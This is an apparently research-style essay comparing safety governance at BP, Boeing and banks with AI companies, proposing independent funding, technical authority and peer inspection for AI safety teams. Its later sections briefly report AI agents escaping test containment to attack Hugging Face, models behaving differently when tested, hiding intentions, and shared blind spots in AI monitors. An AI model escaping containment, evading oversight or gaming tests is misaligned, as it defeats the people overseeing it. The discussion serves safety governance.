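After the Texas City refinery explosion, BP developed a way of assessing rare but catastrophic accidents. In January 2010 its staff used it to identify blowouts, uncontrolled flows from a well, as one of the two greatest dangers in its Gulf drilling, and placed the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP applied the full process only to rigs it owned, and it owned one in the Gulf and hired the rest. Some stricter safety terms in BP's contract with Transocean, the Deepwater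 Horizon's owner, were due to take effect in September 2010, five months after the explosion on the rig.

BP's planners estimated that losing control of the Macondo well would cost $1 million to $3 million, because they were thinking of a ruined borehole, not a blowout. For a risk of that size, BP's rules called for further precautions only where they were worth the cost, and the planners proposed none. The blowout that followed eventually cost BP more than $60 billion.

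The executive in charge of drilling had several cost targets in his performance contract but no goals for process safety. About eight months before the accident, Transocean's president noticed a similar gap in his own company. He wrote to colleagues that the measures they used to predict accidents were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. On 8 March 2010, the crew took more than half an hour to respond when fluid started entering the same well. BP did not formally investigate, and a BP supervisor later said he had not known he was supposed to report such an event.

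Commercial pressure does not explain every mistake on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The national commission concluded that decisions by BP, Transocean and the cementing contractor, Halliburton, saved time and money, but that the people making them often did not understand the danger. BP's recent safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent, which probably made it harder to take the risks seriously.

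The commission found a related conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, which both wrote technical safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry representatives told the commission that the standards had fallen so low that almost any operator could meet them. The US government had adopted many of these standards as official rules, so lowering them also weakened the regulator.

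### BP's new safety function

In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central department called Safety & Operational Risk, whose head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010) describes a department that would place its own experts in refineries and exploration projects, audit whether those operations followed common standards, and have authority to intervene in any of BP's technical work. It was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

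This design corrected much of what had gone wrong before, when a safety specialist who disagreed with a refinery manager could only try to persuade him. The specialist on site now belonged to a separate department and could stop the job, and the head of that department could take the dispute to the chief executive. The design resembles the technical authority that NASA's investigators had wanted for the shuttle, except that BP's department could not appeal past the chief executive, who was also responsible for profits.

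BP had also appointed a new safety chief after Texas City. A company spokesman told Claims Journal that Bly's role would be stronger because his representatives could intervene. It is unclear how often they did, so outsiders can't easily judge whether managers came to accept this power or the representatives learned to avoid using it. BP has not had another accident on the scale of Macondo, but in September 2022 a fire at a refinery it ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers.

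### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

Many of the engineers who approved the 737 MAX for the US government were Boeing employees, so Boeing did not have to overrule a safety department to get what it wanted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has delegated such work to people in the industry for decades because it could not hire enough specialists to check every part itself.

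Under the older system, the FAA chose individual engineers at a manufacturer and dealt with them directly. In 2011 the national commission on Deepwater Horizon called this "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". By then the FAA had moved Boeing to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company selected and managed the engineers. Boeing proposes a plan for showing that part of an aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA decides whether to review the evidence itself or delegate the review. If it delegates, an engineer paid by Boeing, known as a unit member, examines the tests and analysis and signs the approval on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 Boeing had about 1,500 unit members, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

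Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. A US House committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that some unit members had known about problems with the aircraft and not told the FAA, while others had raised concerns inside Boeing without getting the design changed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

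Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure in 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply, but the results still gave Boeing good reason to investigate further.

Some of the pressure at Boeing came from its promise to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one. An engineer who drew attention to MCAS could have triggered that discount, costing Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars on sales to a single customer.

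Government engineers would not necessarily have done better. FAA staff did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become after Boeing changed it during development. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Reviewers who are not paid by the company offer little protection if their managers at the regulator also want the aircraft approved on time.

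### Boeing's reforms since 2019

Boeing created a board safety committee in 2019 and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of aircraft programme managers. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with company employees who do certification work for the FAA, and gave the FAA more say in choosing them. It also ordered an expert review of safety culture and delegated certification at companies like Boeing.

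The panel of 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024, it reported a "disconnect" between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Employees were confused by the company's several channels for reporting problems, and some hesitated to use them for fear of retaliation. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising how it managed unit members, but managers could still punish a member through pay or by ranking them higher for temporary layoffs.

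The review panel began work in 2023, so it did not examine the accident that later drew wide attention to its findings. On 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the cover for a repair and refitted it without four bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design approval, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, also blamed both Boeing's oversight of its factory and the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

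The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month and required a detailed plan for improving quality. Boeing changed its bonuses so that safety and quality made up 60% of the score for employees in its commercial aircraft business, compared with 10% at Texas City. The effect of this change depends on what Boeing chooses to measure.

The FAA's decisions in autumn 2025 suggest mixed results. In September, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the unit member had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Congress had banned such pressure nearly three years before the alleged incident. Later in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new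 aircraft, in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production cap to 42. These decisions are compatible with the fines, which concerned conduct from at least a year and a half earlier.

### What a chief risk officer does

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) is its equivalent of a safety chief and leads the second of its three lines. The board decides how much the bank is willing to lose, for example if interest rates rise by two percentage points. The CRO turns that decision into limits for each business, checks whether traders and lenders stay within them, and reports any breach.

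Lenders bring in a bank's profits, so a chief risk officer (CRO) who objects to their decisions depends heavily on having someone else to appeal to. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British government review led by David Walker recommended that CROs report to the board's risk committee as well as to an executive, and that dismissing a CRO require the board's agreement. US rules require the CRO of a large bank to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee. A CRO who reported only to the chief executive would need that executive's permission to raise concerns about the executive's own strategy.

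### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, formed in 2001 by the merger of the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, grew quickly. Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the directors the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. The bank then gave its top risk post to a sales executive with no background in risk management.

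HBOS rejected Moore's account, and an investigation it commissioned from its auditor, KPMG, did not uphold his complaints. Most of his work had concerned sales in the bank's branches, while its largest losses came from lending to companies, especially property developers, so keeping him might not have saved HBOS. But other risk staff saw what happened to a colleague who challenged the people bringing in the revenue.

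The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines model in 2013 also investigated HBOS and called the bank's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". Successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field, had less influence than the bank's divisions, and expected their next promotion to be elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a lending division has a reason to stay on good terms with it. HBOS's corporate division lost about £25 billion on its loans, and the bank needed a takeover and a government rescue to survive.

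Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had nobody working as chief risk officer for about eight months from April 2022. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next morning.

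The vacancy probably made things worse, but it can't have been the main cause. The bank bought most of the bonds while the CRO was still in post, and government supervisors later judged that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The directors had noticed some of the trouble, since their risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank's internal models had projected losses beyond its limits. Instead of reducing the risk, managers changed the models' assumptions, which made the projected losses smaller. They also removed some of the bank's protection against rising rates, which raised short-term profits. Executives' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns, not on any measure of risk. A confident CRO might have objected to these decisions, but the post was vacant for most of 2022.

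### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

In the best-known study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the risk functions of just over 70 of the largest listed US banks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and among its best-paid employees, if that officer's pay was close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

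In a 2012 study of US banks, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the financial crisis than those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. The difference was statistically significant.

Neither result proves that appointing a powerful CRO makes a bank safer. A cautious board might refuse to lend to property speculators and also pay its CRO well, and the bank would then lose less in a crash even if the CRO never changed a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, but a board can become more cautious and strengthen its risk staff in the same year. The results could also understate a CRO's effect, because a bank that has just taken on a lot of risk may hire a stronger CRO to deal with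 it.

In a 2017 study of 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reported that banks which appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. They suggested that the new CROs aimed to get the best return for a given amount of risk, and that other managers felt freer to take risks once an expert was watching them.

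The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pernell and colleagues examined only whether a bank had a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the CRO's standing. Together they suggest that creating the post does little good, and may do harm, unless the CRO has enough status to refuse profitable business. HBOS, which always had a head of risk, fits this pattern.

### Warning signs the cases share

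An auditor could have found most of the weaknesses at these companies before anything went wrong, using records that the companies already kept.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The top safety post loses rank, goes to someone without experience, or stays empty | BP after the merger; HBOS; Silicon Valley Bank | Reporting lines, the holder's career, and days without a permanent holder |
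| Bonuses reward cost or profit and ignore the risk of a disaster | BP; Silicon Valley Bank | The bonus formula and its weights |
| Overdue safety work accumulates | Texas City | The share of agreed repairs finished on time |
| Managers change a measurement instead of reducing the risk | Silicon Valley Bank | Dates of changes to models and limits, compared with dates of breaches |
| The people being checked control the checkers' careers | Boeing; HBOS | Who decides pay, promotion and layoffs |
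| Bad news disappears on its way to the top | BP; Boeing | Local reports, compared with what the board received |

Investigators usually look for signs like these after they know a refinery has exploded, and they seldom examine refineries that have not. BP's Baker panel, a partial exception, found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, though only the one at Texas City had suffered a major disaster. The signs are therefore a poor guide to when or where an accident will happen, and a manager may well ignore them for a whole career without having one. But checking them costs little, and several can change within a budget year, long before a company has had enough accidents to show a trend.

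## Do the lessons of other industries apply to AI companies?

Lessons from submarines, space shuttles and refineries apply best to the parts of an AI company's work that resemble ordinary engineering, such as isolating a test system and responding to its alarms. They are less useful for judging what a new model might do, because nobody has settled how to measure that. Scholars also disagree about why accidents happen in any industry, and their theories lead to different advice for safety teams.

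### Four theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, studied the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted on that misunderstanding. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

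Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why air traffic controllers, aircraft carrier crews and some nuclear plant operators did hurried, dangerous work with hardly any serious errors. *Organizing for Reliability*, an account from inside this research, recalls the interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), staff at such "high-reliability organisations" treat small irregularities as warnings, take maintenance seriously, check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find a culprit.

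The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) that the Berkeley group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) adds that both schools confuse reliability with safety. For example, the internet connection on the systems that Irregular ran for Anthropic's hacking tests was dangerous because it worked reliably.

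Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses, even though the United States had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident and its armed forces looked like a success for high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

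Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also found that military organisations had reasons to play down near misses, which limited what they learned. But these incidents don't settle the argument, since a defender of the armed forces can reply that the fighters stayed on the ground.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how competent people come to accept a danger. NASA's engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's boosters. They recorded the damage and discussed it openly, but each safe landing made it seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It can happen without wrongdoing, because people can drift into danger while following their own procedures.

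| Theory | Prediction for an AI safety team | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow's normal accidents | Some failures will get past even an excellent team, and extra monitors may cause new ones | Years of complicated agent tests without an unforeseen interaction |
| High reliability | A team that studies small failures and can stop work will prevent most large ones | Serious accidents at companies that do this well |
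| Sagan's organisational politics | The company will play down near misses, so the team will learn too little from them | Full reports of near misses that embarrass senior managers |
| Vaughan's normalisation | The team will sincerely come to accept a growing danger | Rules that tighten after a warning, even when no harm followed |

The attack on Hugging Face fits Vaughan's account better than Perrow's. The agents exploited links between systems that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, as Perrow would expect. But people have no time to react in a tightly coupled system, and OpenAI's staff had nearly eight weeks between first noticing the agents' messages and stopping the tests.

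### What AI companies share with older industries

AI companies face the schedule pressure that weakened safety at NASA and Boeing, and their worst failures would also be rare and severe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that Vaughan's theory applies to AI companies. It looks for four mechanisms and finds all of them there: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, divisions of labour that keep bad news from decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, it becomes harder to demand stricter tests for the next one.

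Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX as their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how organisations drift, but not how often drifting ends in disaster. They also accept that resignations and rewritten safety policies could be signs of companies learning under difficult conditions.

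They suggest checking whether a company changes its policy after new safety information, which would indicate learning, or loosens it after competitors' moves, which would indicate drift. The recent evidence is mixed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic cited both inconclusive tests and less careful competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI, however, tightened its monitoring rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies may loosen their promises about future models because of competition while tightening everyday rules after accidents, but a handful of revisions can't establish a pattern.

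Drift can also affect the companies that use AI. Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea in an essay about businesses that treat a model's unpredictable output as reliable. The programmer Simon Willison, who discussed the essay in December 2025, worried that nobody would care about the danger until an attack caused serious economic harm.

AI companies also depend on staff to report bad news, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say that some of its employees have become afraid to do so. Appointing an official critic may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was an exercise. They argue that critics need independence, protection from retaliation, influence over decisions and information. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team meets at least the last of these requirements.

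### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies have much less accident data than airlines or nuclear power stations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the industry had not yet had a major accident, which makes the risks hard for insurers to estimate. Near misses are now more common. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a forum post, says that METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience documented incidents with rogue agents between January and May 2026. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposed that a good system for learning from small incidents could reconcile Perrow's pessimism about preventing accidents with the Berkeley group's optimism. Such a system would probably improve containment quickly, because escapes leave logs. It would reveal less about a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

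The lack of an agreed engineering standard is a more serious obstacle. A shipyard knows what pressure a submarine's valve must withstand. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework and found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently during them. Containment has firmer standards, because an engineer can check whether a network connection is closed.

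AI products also change much faster. The Navy can inspect the same submarine for decades, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear stations, visits each about every two years. An AI company that releases a major model every 110 days would release six or seven between visits. Inspectors would learn more from examining the company's procedures, which last longer than its models.

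AI safety staff also have a different job. A submarine auditor checks work against existing requirements, while an alignment researcher is often trying to work out what the requirements should be. The researcher may also run dangerous experiments, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testers did in 2026, and may therefore need supervision as well as independence. According to Barkett and colleagues, the expertise needed to evaluate the newest models comes from building them. If a company keeps safety staff far from the models to keep them independent, they may no longer understand what they are checking.

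Older industries offer almost no guidance on using AI models for safety work. AI systems now monitor other AI systems and help to run experiments. If a monitor comes from the same family as the model it watches, both may miss the same problems, and changing who manages the monitor would not fix that. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here, because a company that adds ten monitors based on one model may have much less protection than it thinks. It would need to test the monitors separately, and have people or a quite different system check a sample of their work.

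### Critics from both directions

Some critics think AI is too unlike older technologies for the comparison to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly about weapons and international control. Critics of such work object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that even a failed analogy can be useful, since finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson. This is a good reason to study submarine safety rules, but not to copy them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly recommends methods from safety engineering but warns that they can be difficult to transfer.

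Other critics complain that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the field has redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in ways that strip them of their substance. In other industries, a safety case has to support a specific claim about a specific use. A general-purpose model isn't limited to specific uses, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If that is right, reorganising a safety team can't make up for selling a product with too many uses to analyse. A company could respond by making narrower claims, for example that one version of a model is safe enough for one group of customers.

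Safety scientists and AI researchers also disagree about which dangers matter. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on disasters from hypothetical future systems because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real organisations. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering leaves out some of its researchers' work. Both sides could accept the same organisational reforms, since an unread warning is a problem whether it concerns a biased medical algorithm or an escaped agent.

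### Separate funding

NASA's safety offices got their money from the programmes they checked, and embedded AI safety teams similarly depend on the managers who build the models for their budgets. To make the people who judge whether models are safe financially independent of those managers, a company's board would have to set their budget, preferably for several years at a time. The budget would need to include a percentage of the company's total computing power, because a fixed amount soon becomes trivial. The head of model development could comment on the budget but not cut it. Researchers who build safeguards into models could stay on that executive's budget, since they work with the engineers every day.

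The board would also have to keep the head of model development out of decisions about evaluators' pay and promotion. Barkett and colleagues would go further and give safety staff the authority to halt a release, with no override for managers under pressure to ship.

A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power and reserves 3% of it for safety research would set aside $300 million. If a fifth of that sat idle, the company would waste $60 million a year, though lending out spare chips would recover some of it. A less visible drawback is that safety researchers would be more distant from the engineers.

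Directors could defeat the arrangement when revenue falls short of expectations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers often resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. Directors face the same pressure. Delay would be as effective as refusal. NASA, for example, went more than a decade without adopting a recommendation for central funding. A company could also keep the percentage but spend the budget on product filters that it would have paid for anyway.

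### A technical authority that approves exceptions

SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, gives engineers outside the project the power to set requirements and decide on exceptions. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted that the Navy's programme managers can choose only from designs that the technical authority has already accepted, so most decisions need no special permission.

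An AI company would first have to write down its requirements. Some are fairly obvious after 2026. Before anyone starts a hacking test, for example, an engineer would have to show that the network is closed, every task has a solution, and the monitors are running. Senior engineers from outside model development would own these rules and sign their names to any exception. Researchers testing Heron, the invented model, would have to ask them before switching off a slow monitor. The senior engineers might refuse, or allow it for two days on a smaller model with somebody watching.

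*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explores a method for finding such requirements. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls what and what information they get back, and asks how each instruction could be missing, wrong or late. For OpenAI's tests, one instruction is "stop the run". The analyst would have asked what an on-call engineer needs to know before giving it, and whether reports from earlier incidents would reach that engineer.

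Large internet companies already use a milder version of this power to keep their services running. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, in which a team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, the team delays new features. Executives can often overrule the delay, but only by going through a formal review that is deliberately unpleasant. The method works partly because outages lose the company money. It also accepts some failures, so it would suit problems like late safety reviews or monitor breakdowns better than escapes, because even one escape may be too many.

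A company would need about ten specialists to keep two on duty at all hours, and they would have to be as capable as the researchers asking for exceptions. The company would probably spend less on their salaries than it would lose to delays without them, because expensive chips sit idle whenever a large training run waits for a decision.

The greatest threat is that exceptions become routine. After a booster seal was severely damaged in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight. Having a formal procedure for exceptions helped make the danger seem normal. An AI company could have each exception expire when the model changes, and tell the board how many exceptions the authority has granted.

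The authority could also fail if its standards are weak. To judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, for example, the authority's engineers might have only the model builders' own evidence, and would end up either refusing everything or approving whatever sounded reasonable. The authority should therefore start with containment and monitoring, and take on more as evaluation methods improve.

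Managers could also bypass the process. Kroll and colleagues count Scorpion, a submarine that sank in 1968, among the vessels SUBSAFE covered, and write that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. The Navy excludes Scorpion from the programme's record because it was not certified. Either way, an approval process can't protect anything that doesn't go through it, and at an AI company, models for internal use are the most likely to be left out.

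### Peer inspection

An AI version of INPO would require companies to let rivals' employees interview their staff, read incident records and watch a hacking test being prepared. The inspectors would give each company's chief executive a private grade and share it with the other chief executives. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could be a starting point, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says it has "a very long way to go". *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful that industry bodies can use the companies' expertise.

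The inspections would take little staff time. If six companies each received two visits a year, and each visit took 15 people two weeks, the work would occupy the equivalent of about eight full-time employees. Protecting trade secrets would be harder. AI companies compete far more directly than power companies did, and an inspector from a rival laboratory might learn how Heron's training works, or receive a job offer. The companies could reduce this problem by limiting visits to containment, security and incident response.

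Oil companies faced similar difficulties when the Deepwater Horizon commission asked whether they could copy INPO. The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal cited proprietary information, more varied technology and the risk of breaking competition law as obstacles. AI companies would probably need clear legal permission to discuss safety with their rivals. An independent inspectorate would avoid some of these problems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous assessment by third parties instead of competitors.

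New companies could undermine the system by not joining. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. AI start-ups could say the same, and foreign developers might never join. Insurers help to keep nuclear companies in INPO. In late 2025, however, insurers covered only small and medium AI accidents, so they had little comparable influence over AI companies' precautions against a catastrophe.

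AI companies may also not feel that they share a fate. A 1975 law already made American reactor owners help pay for one another's major accidents, but they created INPO only after Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face has not had a comparable effect on AI companies, and OpenAI kept gaining on Anthropic that summer.

Companies that share a reputation can also have reason to keep quiet about each other's failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Peer inspectors might be reluctant to make a rival's failures public. INPO, however, has passed damaging information about a member to the nuclear regulator. An AI inspectorate would need a similar right to go to the authorities when a company ignored it.

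The American government has been considering a different model, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and a federal agency supervises. Google adopted the idea in June 2026, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Under Google's plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Such a body could have firmer powers than INPO, but a check before release would come too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during internal testing.
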